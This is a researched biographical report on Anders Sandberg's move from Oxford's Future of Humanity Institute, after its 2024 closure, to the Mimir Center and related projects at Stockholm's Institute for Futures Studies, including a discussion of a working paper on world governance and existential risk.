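# Anders Sandberg's Move from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to Stockholm's Mimir Center

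## The Future of Humanity Institute, its closure and Sandberg's place in it

Anders Sandberg is a Swedish researcher who studies the long-term prospects of humanity, from the ways it could die out to the physical limits on what an advanced civilization could do. He arrived at the University of Oxford in January 2006 and spent most of the next eighteen years at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded there in 2005. Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024. Sandberg then took on more work at the Institute for Futures Studies, an independent research foundation in Stockholm that houses the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, while keeping Oxford as a base.

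The fullest account of FHI's history and closure is the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Sandberg warns in the preamble that the report is neither unbiased nor complete. Other former members contributed to it, but the perspective is Sandberg's own. The university's public comments on the closure are only a few sentences long.

### What FHI studied and who paid for it

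FHI started as a three-year project. Its first money came from James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small portion of that gift paid for Bostrom's group, according to *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a magazine history by Ough, a journalist who interviewed many former staff. In the early years, Sandberg was one of only three salaried researchers besides the director.

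Much of FHI's early research concerned the ethics of human enhancement, the use of drugs, implants or other technology to improve healthy people. The European Union funded a project on this, ENHANCE, from 2006 to 2008. Sandberg admits that the institute sometimes had to research less relevant topics to pay the bills. Its members also developed the subject FHI became known for, existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential. They also worked on methods for reasoning about events so rare or so far off that ordinary evidence is scarce.

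Around 2010 the institute wound down most of the enhancement work and turned towards artificial intelligence. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. In 2017 Allan Dafoe joined to set up an AI governance programme, which became the institute's largest team.

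According to Sandberg's footnote in the final report, the Oxford Martin School, which is interdisciplinary and named after its donor, supplied about 60 per cent of the institute's funding between 2005 and 2016. The reinsurance company Amlin and private donors supplied about 20 per cent each, and together these sources gave a little over £4 million. Much larger sums arrived after *Superintelligence*. The European Research Council awarded €2 million for a project on decisions under radical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism (the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources), gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the 2018 grant was the largest that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had ever received.

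With this money FHI grew to around 40 staff just before the pandemic, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors. Researchers could form their own subgroups, and a Research Scholars Programme brought in young people for two years at a time. By then most of the research team were not philosophers, but the Faculty of Philosophy remained FHI's administrative home, so hiring, contracts and grant payments went through a department whose main work was something else.

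### Sandberg's career at Oxford

Sandberg came to this group with a doctorate in computer science from Stockholm University and a thesis on neural network models of memory. The University of Oxford Philosophy Faculty's *Anders Sandberg* page also lists work in 2004 and 2005 as science producer for a Swedish travelling exhibition about the brain. Oxford interviewed Sandberg for the job in July 2005. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, a blog post from the week of the closure, Sandberg (2024) recalls that the panel seemed impressed by broad interdisciplinary knowledge and an ability to design websites, a rare skill among Oxford philosophers at the time. Bostrom and Sandberg already had a connection through the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to radically extend human lives and abilities.

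The records differ slightly on when Sandberg joined FHI. Sandberg writes of being there since 2006, but the faculty's page lists Sandberg at the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics in 2006 and 2007, working on ENHANCE, and dates the FHI fellowship from 2007. The two accounts are easy to reconcile because FHI and the Uehiro Centre shared offices and ran the Oxford part of ENHANCE together.

Sandberg was a James Martin Research Fellow at FHI from 2007, and in 2013 also became senior researcher on the collaboration with Amlin, which examined the risks of a whole insurance industry relying on the same few imperfect catastrophe models. From 2016 Sandberg was a Senior FHI Fellow and Oxford Martin Senior Fellow. Sandberg also kept ties to Sweden, leading a programme on existential risk at Chalmers University in Gothenburg in 2017.

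Sandberg stayed until the last day and handed in a work laptop when the institute shut. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a blog post with the same title as the final report, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) calls Sandberg a driving force at FHI from almost the start to the end. Häggström is a friend of Sandberg's, but the employment record is consistent with his judgement.

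### From the freeze to the closure

FHI's relations with the faculty were poor before any formal measures were taken. Several former staff told Ough that they worsened after a new faculty chair took over in 2018; the chair declined to be interviewed. In 2019 FHI's members held a brainstorming session on threats to the institute's survival. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a book chapter that expands on the magazine history, cites a participant who said many people there had suggested some version of administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze.

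Sandberg writes that the faculty stopped FHI from raising funds or hiring in 2020. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late that year and attributes it to the university, adding that negotiation eased it briefly from time to time. The freeze affected FHI severely because most researchers held contracts of two or three years, and the institute extended only about 30 per cent of them. Under normal conditions, this let Bostrom take chances on unusual candidates and replace those who did not fit. Once FHI could no longer recruit, it shrank as contracts expired.

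FHI had funding available but struggled to use it. A large part of the £13.3 million grant remained unspent, which Sandberg attributes first to the faculty's limited capacity to process new hires and then to the freeze itself. FHI also had difficulty accepting new grants. Jan Kulveit, who had led a forecasting project during the first wave of COVID-19, wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world and had an offer of philanthropic funding. The university's procedures made the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money would have paid for outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

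Sandberg's best-known example of the administrative burden concerns a small grant. The funder and the university had both approved it, but before FHI could spend the money, the faculty had to pay it into the institute's account. That step required FHI's staff to read or write 308 emails. One administrator jokingly made the number a unit of work called "the Oxford". This is a single case, told by the side that suffered from it, and there is no figure for how many emails a comparable grant required from other groups in the faculty. It does show that the friction lay in routine transactions that nobody opposed in principle.

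The institute shrank quickly. In 2021 the AI governance team left the university to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg writes that it left to escape the faculty's restrictions. By June 2022 FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. Senior staff looked for a solution. They considered handing the management to a chief executive while Bostrom kept control of the research, or moving the institute to one of Oxford's colleges, to the Faculty of Physics, or out of the university altogether. None of these plans succeeded. Staff were reluctant to give up the connection with Oxford, and some suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the transfer to Physics, though Ough gives no further evidence of this.

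In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of the remaining staff. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, learned of the coming closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who wanted a computer back. Sandberg's final report came out on 12 April, and FHI closed four days later. FHI's closing statement gives the same sequence in nearly the same words as the report, but it is not independent confirmation because Toby Ord, another senior FHI researcher, put it online.

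### Why Oxford closed it

Oxford has never publicly given a specific reason for closing FHI. In a statement printed by the Oxford Times, the university said "We regularly consider the best structures for conducting our academic research" and that it had decided to close the institute after such consideration. It also recognized FHI's contribution to an emerging field and said it expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work. A spokesperson gave a different statement to the student newspaper Cherwell, quoted in its article *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*. That statement called the closure a "difficult decision" and thanked the research team, without explaining the decision. When Ough sent the university detailed questions, it replied with the first statement.

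Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason for closing FHI was that it lacked the operational bandwidth to manage the institute. Oxford has not contradicted this.

Sandberg's explanation is compatible with this one but more detailed. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg writes that FHI closed because it "did not fit in with the surrounding administrative culture", and compares Oxford to a coral reef, a hard structure that grew haphazardly and left nooks where odd fish could thrive. In this comparison, FHI was a fish that outgrew its hole and could either stay exposed or enlarge the hole and upset the neighbours. Sandberg is harsher in the final report, describing a gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy.

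The same report has a section on FHI's own failures, which gives the account some credibility because Sandberg didn't need to include it. FHI invested too little in university politics and in social ties with the faculty. It made several serious communication mistakes because its members misjudged how other parts of the university would take a message. Sandberg also says "we somewhat failed" to replace FHI's informal early structure with one suited to a larger organization.

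Ough's interviews add detail to those admissions. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offences were small, such as using Gmail when the university wanted Outlook and travelling without filing risk assessments. Once, FHI bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty with the monthly bill. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who built the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a poor delegator who put personal research ahead of the institute's relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom believes it set FHI back administratively by about a year. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar and now a critic, told Ough that Bostrom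 led autocratically and overrode signs that things were going wrong. Cremer also thought a good part of the research was low quality.

Niel Bowerman, assistant director from 2015 to 2017, saw a deeper mismatch between the faculty, which valued papers in prestigious journals that other scholars cite, and FHI, which valued ideas that might improve the world. Häggström starts from a similar contrast and adds a psychological explanation. In his account, people who think it obviously urgent to lower the chance of catastrophe by even one part in a million find it superfluous, almost perverse, to justify that work by the usual academic measures, so they start to skip the rituals. If nobody intervenes, relations with the rest of the university decline and eventually collapse. Häggström calls this "a small speculation", drawn mostly from introspection, and claims no inside knowledge of FHI. His explanation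 fits the minor offences that Ough describes, but it cannot explain why the faculty responded with a freeze rather than a milder remedy.

Critics and parts of the press discussed the closure alongside two scandals. In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a 1996 email in which he told the Extropians' mailing list that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Sandberg posted the apology on Twitter on Bostrom's behalf. The university suspended Bostrom, investigated, and in August 2023 concluded that he did not hold racist views and that the apology was sincere. The other scandal was the collapse in late 2022 of the businesses of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and prominent backer of effective altruism. Cherwell recounted both and quoted Émile Torres, a philosopher who has long attacked the ideas behind FHI as a form of eugenics. The Center for Genetics and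 Society, which has criticized Bostrom since at least 2006, suggested without evidence in *End of the Future of Humanity* that Bankman-Fried's disgrace might have affected Oxford's attitude.

The scandals cannot have caused the freeze, which began about two years before either of them, but they may have influenced the faculty's decision about the contracts in late 2023. Bostrom asked whether the email had played any part, and reports that the university said no. But the suspension prevented him from contacting colleagues or doing any FHI work for months. Ough heard that during this time the university refused to discuss the institute's future with anyone except Bostrom, its director.

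Ough contrasts FHI with the Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional group that worked on related questions and had survived under the same faculty, which suggested that FHI's conduct made the difference. The Global Priorities Institute has since closed too. It gives the end of July 2025 as its closing date and states no reason, so the contrast is now only that it outlasted FHI by fifteen months. Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford also announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy, with entirely new staff, and promised big-picture thinking about the future of AI. The faculty is therefore unlikely to have objected to the subject itself.

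## What Sandberg said about leaving and what would come next

Near the end of *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, the blog post from the week FHI closed, Sandberg described Oxford as a lovely place to live and a home base with many friends. Sandberg was "not leaving Oxford" but would be working more at the Institute for Futures Studies (IFFS) in Stockholm, "another home base", and hoped that the institute's Mimir Center could become "something akin to FHI for all of northern Europe".

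Sandberg commits to staying in Oxford and doing more work at IFFS. He also hopes Mimir will grow into a northern European FHI, but gives no timetable or budget for this and doesn't specify his own role in it. He gives no job title or start date, and doesn't say how he will divide his time between Oxford and Stockholm.

The word "more" is accurate, because Sandberg already had a connection with the Stockholm institute. An old biography from the Center for the Study of Bioethics in Belgrade calls him a research associate of IFFS. It also describes the collaboration with the insurer Amlin as current, which dates the biography to the mid-2010s.

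Sandberg's reasons for staying in Oxford are mostly about the city rather than the university, where the job had ended. Sandberg emailed a new address to thousands of contacts and compared the replies to a premature obituary, only much nicer. Some university ties outlasted the job, at least for a time. Sandberg thanks "my students at Reuben College", which is part of the university. A Nobel Week Dialogue biography from the FHI years lists Sandberg as the college's fellow for Ethics and Values. In November 2025 Sandberg remarked on Bluesky that Oxford in autumn can be nice, especially indoors, which suggests that the city was still at least an occasional base.

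### What Sandberg valued at FHI

Much of the post is about why FHI was worth staying at for so long, which helps explain what Sandberg wanted from a successor. Sandberg writes that Oxford is pleasant and prestigious, but so are other places. FHI stood out for its combination of intellectual "substance and play".

Sandberg uses "substance" to mean work on the questions whose answers would most improve humanity's future, with a real attempt at practical progress. He contrasts this with fashionable fields, where researchers gain more by claiming an interesting result quickly than by making sure that others can build on it. Sandberg doesn't claim that FHI always reached much depth. Its researchers often got stuck on a hard problem, noted that it was worth pursuing and moved on.

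Some of the play was frivolous. FHI's members worked out a theory of which equations written on glass remain true when read from the other side, and Sandberg wrote a paper on what would happen if the Earth turned into blueberries. Other play was closer to exploration, such as trying methods from distant disciplines to see whether they were useful. Sandberg also remembers the members as earnest people who didn't fake interest in a subject or hide their latest obsession.

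The post devotes a section to whiteboards. Sandberg believes in the extended mind hypothesis, which holds that tools outside the head can be part of a person's mind, and regards FHI's shared boards as a working memory for the whole institute. Meetings, emails and memos also spread information, but they take time and interrupt people, whereas a glance at the main board showed what colleagues were thinking about. People wipe small boards too soon, and a board in someone's office invites less collaboration than one in a common room. Sandberg often found that a quick test calculation on a public board drew others into an informal discussion, which provided immediate criticism and sometimes grew into a long collaboration. When FHI moved to a larger floor of its first building, Sandberg insisted on more boards and got a 200-degree panorama of them.

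FHI lost that room when it moved to another building in 2021, well before it closed. Ough reports that the new offices had no such panorama and that senior staff came in less often. The FHI that Sandberg describes warmly is therefore largely that of the 2010s, and a successor "akin to FHI" would presumably have to resemble the institute of those years.

Sandberg also thinks that people overlook FHI's value as a meeting point. Newcomers learned about its ideas and unsolved problems from staff who remembered them, and communities formed because people worked near each other. Sandberg suggests that organizations founded for a particular task often become important because people meet there. This is hard for the Mimir Center to match. A researcher can bring ideas and contacts to Stockholm, but chance conversations need enough people in the same building, and someone with two home bases is away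 from each part of the time.

### Research outside a university

Sandberg also asks whether the change means leaving academia, and answers that IFFS is "certainly academic, but not part of a university". Sandberg writes that more and more research happens in places like this, including think tanks, research start-ups and focused research organizations, which are set up to solve one defined problem.

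Sandberg criticises universities cautiously, finding it "not entirely clear" that modern academia is the best setting for the planned research. Sandberg mentions incentives that favour the wrong kind of work, the flaws of peer review and citation counts, and political and cultural biases in the choice of subjects, but refers to the large literature on these complaints rather than arguing for them. Sandberg still praises Oxford's research and its formal gowns. Moving to an independent institute removes a university faculty's administration but solves only some of the problems Sandberg lists, because researchers who publish in journals face peer review and citation counts wherever they work.

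Sandberg also had a more personal reason. At 25, Sandberg had a brief crisis about what 25 years had produced, concluded that they had mostly gone into learning, and resolved to spend the next 25 putting that learning to use. The question came back at 50, and this time Sandberg concluded, "I had taken opportunities as they arose, but not really created my own opportunities." The post ends with the thought that now is the time to create some.

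Sandberg turned 50 in July 2022, more than a year before the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. The closure therefore didn't cause this dissatisfaction, although it gave Sandberg an occasion to act on it. It is less clear what the new opportunities would be. Doing more work at an institute where Sandberg was already an associate looks like taking an existing opportunity, unless Sandberg meant to help build the Mimir Center into the institute that the post hopes for.

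### Why Sandberg wanted several institutes

Sandberg thinks FHI closed too soon, but he doesn't think organizations should last forever. Movements follow one another as species do in an ecosystem. In Sandberg's account, the transhumanism of the 1990s led to rationalism, a movement concerned with reasoning well, and rationalism led to effective altruism. Both later movements drew in many people who would once have become transhumanists. Successful movements can also become stable but useless, or fill up with imitators and gatekeepers. A friend of Sandberg's proposed closing every organization after twenty years and restarting it if people still needed it.

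Sandberg believes FHI avoided that kind of decay, but that its members developed a shared picture of the world and the future that perhaps needed more constant challenge. He therefore hopes for more organizations "like FHI but not thinking alike", and names Mimir, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in the United States among them. Close ties within an institute help its members develop substantial ideas, while keeping institutes separate lets them criticize each other and try different approaches. Sandberg also compares the field to what ecologists call a metapopulation, a group of separate populations of the same species. A metapopulation can survive the loss of one population, just as a field with many institutes can survive the closure of one.

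Häggström also named Mimir that week as a place where FHI's people and ideas could continue to flourish. His other examples were the Cambridge and American institutes and Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which has since closed too. That closure supports Sandberg's point about not relying on a single institute. But Häggström links to Sandberg's post, so his choice of Mimir is not an independent assessment of its prospects.

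Wanting a new FHI is somewhat at odds with wanting institutes that think differently. If the Mimir Center closely resembles FHI and relies on one of FHI's longest-serving researchers, it may inherit FHI's shared picture of the future. Sandberg does not discuss this. Mimir could most naturally satisfy both wishes by copying FHI's way of working but reaching its own conclusions.

### Advice for anyone starting another FHI

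Sandberg gives more practical advice in FHI's final report, which came out a few days before the blog post. His first point is that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is more valuable than a large sum, because it lets researchers write about a subject before it becomes fashionable and stay with it until a field exists. FHI's own finances illustrate this, since money was short at first and later hard to spend.

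Sandberg recommends tolerating eccentrics and shielding them from most of the host's bureaucracy. FHI held very few planning meetings, and most of its meetings were for discussing ideas. Sandberg also advises against strict credential requirements. FHI found it nearly impossible to hire senior researchers whose discipline belonged to another faculty, and the preference for conventional academic careers in practice kept it from hiring some candidates from under-represented groups. Administrators also need to understand the purpose of the research, and the best ones at FHI joined the discussions and helped write papers.

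Sandberg warns against ignoring institutional politics, even inside the protective bubble. He suggests finding friendly people in the host organization who can translate between the two cultures.

The advice on contracts is harder to reconcile with the rest. Sandberg favours FHI's short renewable contracts because the university made it practically impossible to dismiss anyone. As a side effect, the contracts tended to select people who loved the work over those who wanted a career. But Sandberg also says that long-term research needs stability, and concedes in the blog post that the high turnover was "not great career-wise" and "really bit us once we could not hire".

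The two pieces of advice are compatible if the institute and its funding are stable, even though individual jobs are not. An institute can replace people every few years as long as it can recruit, which FHI could not do during the hiring freeze. Short contracts therefore made FHI more dependent on the faculty's goodwill. They also worked only because a few senior researchers, including Sandberg, stayed much longer and provided the local memory praised in the blog post. FHI used short contracts because it was hard to dismiss people at Oxford, which may not be true elsewhere.

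An unnamed FHI member quoted by Sandberg doubts that any template would work. In this member's view, FHI depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture, and shielding them from outside constraints helped only because they were already there. An administrator who copied only the structure would miss what made FHI work. Sandberg partly agrees, and concludes that founders should first ask which important topics they want to work on. By that test, the people and questions the Mimir Center attracts will matter more than how closely its organization resembles FHI's.

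### Later remarks

Sandberg has said little in public about the move since April 2024. The most substantial later comment is in *The Misfit Prodigy*, where Sandberg told Ough that today's culture is too risk-averse and pessimistic, and that the world might make better progress with more places like FHI. Sandberg's examples of creative clusters include the cafés of 1920s Vienna and Xerox PARC, the Californian laboratory that developed much of modern personal computing. Sandberg did not claim that FHI came close to their level. The argument fits the hope for Mimir, but Sandberg was speaking about such clusters in general.

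Ough describes the move more definitely than Sandberg does. He writes that Sandberg "has joined" Mimir, where the research brief looks as eclectic as FHI's, and compares him to a Galápagos finch that has changed islands without having to change its diet. The comparison fits Sandberg's research better than his location, because he said he planned to keep a base in both places.

Interviewers have mostly asked Sandberg about topics other than the move. The host of unNatural Selection's podcast interview *Intelligence Eats Reality* introduces him as a researcher at the Mimir Center who was at FHI from 2006 to 2024, but never brings up the move. The topic list for the Future of Life Institute's *What Happens After Superintelligence?* (2025) includes the waste heat of data centres and the inertia of governments but not FHI or Stockholm, although the show notes link to Sandberg's page on the Mimir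 Center's website.

In September 2026, Sandberg appeared on the computer security podcast IT-säkerhetspodden in a Swedish-language episode, *Anders Sandberg om allt du behöver veta om AI 2026* (2026), which introduced Sandberg as a researcher at the Stockholm institute. Sandberg opened by joking about playing the film villain who strokes a cat and owns a few lasers, which the institute had no budget for. Sandberg's first-person profile on the IFFS website describes the FHI fellowship in the past tense and gives no reason for the change.

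## What the records show about the Mimir Center and Sandberg's role

The Institute for Futures Studies (IFFS), where Sandberg took on more work, is much older than the Mimir Center, and most of its research has nothing to do with the distant future. The Swedish government founded it in 1973, following a debate in the 1960s about how present ways of life affect later generations. According to its *About us* page, it began in the Prime Minister's Office and became an independent research foundation in 1987. The government still appoints the board and pays a subsidy, and research councils and other outside funders supply the rest of the money.

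The Institute for Futures Studies (IFFS) has the task of studying the future and encouraging public debate about it. The board appoints a director, who writes and leads a research programme for four to six years at a time. IFFS had 108 staff and 74 research projects, according to its annual activity report, *Verksamhetsrapport 2024* (2025). Many of the projects concern more immediate matters, such as organized crime, the integration of young immigrants and discrimination in hiring.

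### A center that is formally a project

The activity report lists the Mimir Center as one of the 74 projects, in the same group as studies of climate ethics and nuclear waste, although its name suggests a separate institution. The Swedish entry describes it as a "planned" research environment, though the project was then in its second year. The institute's English page, *The Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research*, omits that word and gives the center's mission as "world leading, rigorous academic basic research" on the long-term future of civilization.

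The page sets out six areas of research:

- the long-term management of outer space
- the climate crisis, planetary boundaries and systemic vulnerabilities
- stagnation, social collapse and lasting disorder
- relations between humans and animals
- decision-making and strategic planning under great uncertainty
- personal identity and emulated minds, meaning minds that run as computer models of brains

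Several of these are close to Sandberg's interests. The list does not include artificial intelligence, the subject of FHI's largest team. IFFS covered AI in other projects, including a six-year study of automated decisions in the public sector.

According to IFFS, Mimir's grant was SEK 11.2 million (roughly €1 million) for 2023 to 2025. Only five of the institute's 2024 projects had larger grants. But over three years it would pay for only a few full-time researchers, and it is about a sixteenth of the £13.3 million that Open Philanthropy gave FHI in 2018. The grant came through Effective Giving, which advises philanthropists. The Swedish wording presents Effective Giving as an intermediary, and IFFS does not name the original donor.

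Sandberg is one of eight project members and has never been listed as the center's leader. The philosopher Karim Jebari led it first, and another philosopher, Joe Roussos, later took over. IFFS still listed Jebari as leader in its report for 2024, so Roussos probably took over after that year. Six of the other seven members are philosophers, and the seventh, Emma Engström, has a doctorate in environmental modelling. By contrast, philosophers were a minority at FHI in its later years.

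Several members also ran other projects. In 2024 Jebari was leading a study of how to finance nuclear waste storage over generations, and Roussos one on the role of experts in crises. Sandberg appears in that year's project list only under Mimir. The list doesn't show how many hours he worked there or how much of the grant, if any, went to his salary.

The activity report does show Sandberg taking part in the center's work soon after FHI closed. In June 2024 he attended a Mimir workshop in Stockholm on animals, space and long-term wellbeing. Participants discussed whether space exploration could accidentally spread sentient life to other planets, for instance through escaped bacteria that later evolve, and whether people should ever spread life on purpose. The same month, Sandberg, Jebari, Roussos and two colleagues spoke in Hong Kong at a workshop on ethics, technology and the future, which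 Mimir organized with a research center on catastrophic risk at Lingnan University.

### World governance and the time of perils

One of those colleagues, Julia Adler, also helped organize the Stockholm workshop but is not among the eight listed members. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025), a working paper, is a good example of the center's research. It examines whether humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period that will end, a question that Bostrom and Ord had made prominent at FHI.

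The "time of perils" hypothesis holds that the risk of extinction per unit of time is much higher now than it used to be, will stay high for a few centuries, and will then fall permanently to a very low level. Few researchers dispute that the risk has risen, but the predicted fall is more controversial. The philosopher David Thorstad has complained that its supporters hardly argue for it, and Jebari and Adler try to supply the argument.

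The value of preventing a catastrophe now depends on whether the risk later falls. Ord puts the risk of extinction or irreversible collapse this century at one in six. If that risk never changed, humanity's chance of lasting *n* centuries would be (5/6)^*n*, or about 16 per cent for a thousand years, and the average survival time would be about six centuries. Preventing a catastrophe now would then protect a fairly short future. If the risk instead stayed at one in six for two centuries and then dropped to one in 10,000 per century, the expected future would be about 7,000 centuries, and preventing the same catastrophe would be worth far more.

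Jebari and Adler expect politics to cause the fall. They define a "world system of governance" as global institutions that make war between states much less likely, settle disputes with an authority that states accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. Such a system could be a world state with a monopoly on force, or a union of sovereign states so closely bound that they no longer fight.

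Such a system would reduce extinction risk in three ways. It would make war between great powers less likely, and only such a war could plausibly release enough nuclear weapons to threaten the whole species. It would also weaken the rivalry that leads great powers to develop dangerous technology carelessly even in peacetime. The authors' example is the Soviet bioweapons programme, which could produce up to 90 tons of weaponized smallpox and accidentally released anthrax in 1979. They expect the same rivalry to make AI more dangerous. Finally, it would help states cooperate on problems that none can solve alone. Carl Sagan argued that without trusted global institutions, a system for deflecting asteroids would increase extinction risk, and a system of governance could provide that trust.

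Jebari and Adler draw on three schools of international relations to argue that such a system is likely to emerge. Realists think states act mainly to survive in a world without a higher authority. Some concluded after 1945 that nuclear weapons had made this arrangement untenable. Daniel Deudney proposes institutions through which states would jointly restrain each other's weapons. Constructivists give more weight to ideas such as honour and recognition. Alexander Wendt, the main example, argues that people and states will keep struggling until others recognize them as equals, that only a world state can guarantee this recognition, and that one will probably exist within about 200 years. Liberals expect trade, international institutions and democracy to reinforce each other until war becomes practically impossible.

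The paper also answers several objections. Thorstad calculates that a world government would have only about 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction as the United States has, because Americans already make up 4.2 per cent of humanity. Jebari and Adler reply that the benefit of a world government comes from removing the causes of war and arms races, so it does not depend on how much a government cares about extinction. This is a good answer, because two governments that both badly want to survive can still end up in an arms race.

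Jebari and Adler have more trouble answering the realist John Mearsheimer, who doubts that a world system will emerge at all. He argues that oceans prevent any state from dominating the globe and that powerful states use institutions for their own ends. Jebari and Adler answer the first point by citing nuclear-powered fleets, satellites and cyber warfare. They leave the second to the liberals who dispute it, although it is the more serious threat to their case. They argue that the system would arrive within centuries rather than millennia by extrapolating from the growth of international institutions and of trade, which rose from about 25 per cent of global GDP in 1972 to 63 per cent in 2022. That trend covers only fifty years, and their argument needs it to continue for much longer.

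The hypothesis also requires the fall in risk to be permanent. Jebari and Adler's evidence for this is mostly that the theorists who predict a world system also predict that it would last. Deudney's version applies only if Earth remains the only geopolitical actor. But the enormous future populations that make extinction so bad in these arguments would mostly live in space, where that condition would no longer hold. Jebari and Adler conclude that the centuries and perhaps millennia after the time of perils are likely to be survivable, but they admit that the argument may not support a future of a billion years.

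In the foreword to the activity report, Gustaf Arrhenius, the director of IFFS and a member of Mimir, writes that the center has produced findings on how a global system of governance could radically reduce existential risks. If this refers to Jebari and Adler's research, the claim is too broad, because they consider only extinction. A world state that became a permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe, and they do not weigh that danger against the benefits.

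Sandberg is not an author of the paper, so it is evidence about the center rather than his own research. It fits the hope for institutes that resemble FHI but take different approaches. Jebari and Adler share FHI's concern with the very long term but use theories of international relations that had little to do with FHI's best-known work.

### Sandberg's affiliations by date

After the old Belgrade biography, the next clear record of Sandberg's connection with IFFS is his 2022 Nobel Week Dialogue biography. It gives his main post as senior research fellow at FHI and lists several research associate posts, including ones at IFFS and the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. The Mimir project started in 2023, while FHI was still open. IFFS does not record when each member joined, so Sandberg may have belonged to Mimir for more than a year before FHI closed.

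In July 2026, Sandberg's IFFS profile still listed an association with the Uehiro Centre. It also named the Belgrade centre, the AI Objectives Institute and ALLFED, a non-profit that works on feeding people after global disasters. The latest dated evidence of his IFFS affiliation is the September 2026 episode of IT-säkerhetspodden.

The status of the two Oxford affiliations is less certain. The evidence for the Uehiro association is Sandberg's own profile, which gives no date or duties for it. The 2026 profile leaves out the Reuben College fellowship, but a short profile can omit a current post, so it is unclear whether the fellowship has ended. No public source gives the date of Sandberg's appointment as an IFFS researcher, his salary, his working hours or the length of any contract.

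Some biographies are out of date. The World Economic Forum still lists Sandberg as a James Martin Research Fellow at FHI on a page with a 2026 copyright notice. The Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that promotes advanced technology, also describes Sandberg in the present tense as being at FHI, directly above a recording of a talk from 2026. The University of Oxford Philosophy Faculty dates the FHI post "2007 - present". FHI closed in April 2024, so these entries are not evidence that Sandberg still works at Oxford.

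### PRESCIENT and Mimir after 2025

Sandberg also belongs to PRESCIENT, a newer research centre at the Institute for Futures Studies (IFFS). It studies the social consequences of emerging technologies, chiefly AI but also biotechnology, synthetic biology, quantum computing and robotics. Arrhenius leads it with Pontus Strimling, a professor of analytical sociology. The institute's *PRESCIENT* page lists Sandberg under computer science, as one of sixteen participating researchers besides the two leaders.

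PRESCIENT has four areas of work. Its researchers plan to make quantitative forecasts of how technologies will affect jobs, inequality and social cohesion, with explicit ranges of uncertainty. Philosophers and political theorists will assess which of those futures are desirable and how to make decisions when the risks are poorly understood. A third group will turn the research into scenarios and recommendations for governments, and engineers will build open-source models and other tools in an on-site laboratory. The centre plans to rely mostly on long-term grants and take on some projects for companies and other organizations under rules that protect its independence. The IFFS page lists no grant amounts or starting date. Much of its description is in the future tense, so it shows the centre's plans more than its results.

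Six of the nine people on Mimir's page, including Sandberg, Jebari and Roussos, also appear on PRESCIENT's. But Mimir was set up for basic research on the long-term future of civilization, while PRESCIENT concentrates on consequences over decades and on tools governments can use. PRESCIENT will also measure its success partly by media exposure, use in legislation and academic citations. Sandberg had complained about the influence of citation counts in universities, and PRESCIENT may not avoid that problem.

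The overlap in staff does not show that PRESCIENT replaced Mimir, and PRESCIENT's page does not mention the older center. IFFS has not announced on Mimir's page that the project closed or was extended after 2025. In the IFFS profile *Karim Jebari*, as it stood in August 2026, Jebari wrote that he had "recently led" the center, which "explored" long-term issues, but also that he was developing an educational board game for policymakers "within the framework of Mimir". The past tense may refer only to his time as leader, and the game suggests that at least some work under Mimir's name continued after the listed end date.

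## Which lines of research continued after April 2024

After FHI closed, Sandberg kept working on all four of his main subjects: grand futures, brain emulation, improbable catastrophes and artificial intelligence. He has since produced mostly talks, interviews and essays on them, and few research papers. The 2024 activity report of the Institute for Futures Studies (IFFS) lists one publication under his name, "Never eat a Pigeon with a Pumpkin", which he wrote with L. Fisher for the Oxford Symposium on Food and Cookery. It models how unsupported beliefs arise and become fixed, a subject outside these four. He and Fisher had already published together on the governance of global catastrophes in 2022.

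The clearest record of Sandberg's own research in 2025 is for a one-year project funded by the Sätila Foundation. The Institute for Futures Studies (IFFS) names him as principal investigator on its page *The technology futures and limits project*. The project aimed to explore the fundamental limits of technology through mathematical models and case studies, with AI and whole brain emulation as examples, so it touches on three of the four subjects. IFFS presents it as separate from the Mimir Center and lists no results from it.

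### Grand futures

Sandberg uses the term "grand futures" for research into the physical limits of what advanced civilizations could achieve. Nobody can predict what a civilization will want in a million years, so he calculates limits that would apply whatever it chose. For example, it could not send a signal faster than light or collect more energy from a star than the star emits.

Sandberg gave a talk called "How Fast Can We Build a Dyson Sphere?" at a Foresight Institute event in the UK in 2026. A Dyson sphere is a swarm of solar collectors around a star, and its builders might take Mercury apart for material. A rough calculation, not taken from Sandberg, puts the energy needed to overcome the planet's gravity at about 1.8 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun emits in about 80 minutes. Builders who relied on sunlight could not finish sooner than that, and in practice they would need far longer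 because they would start with few collectors.

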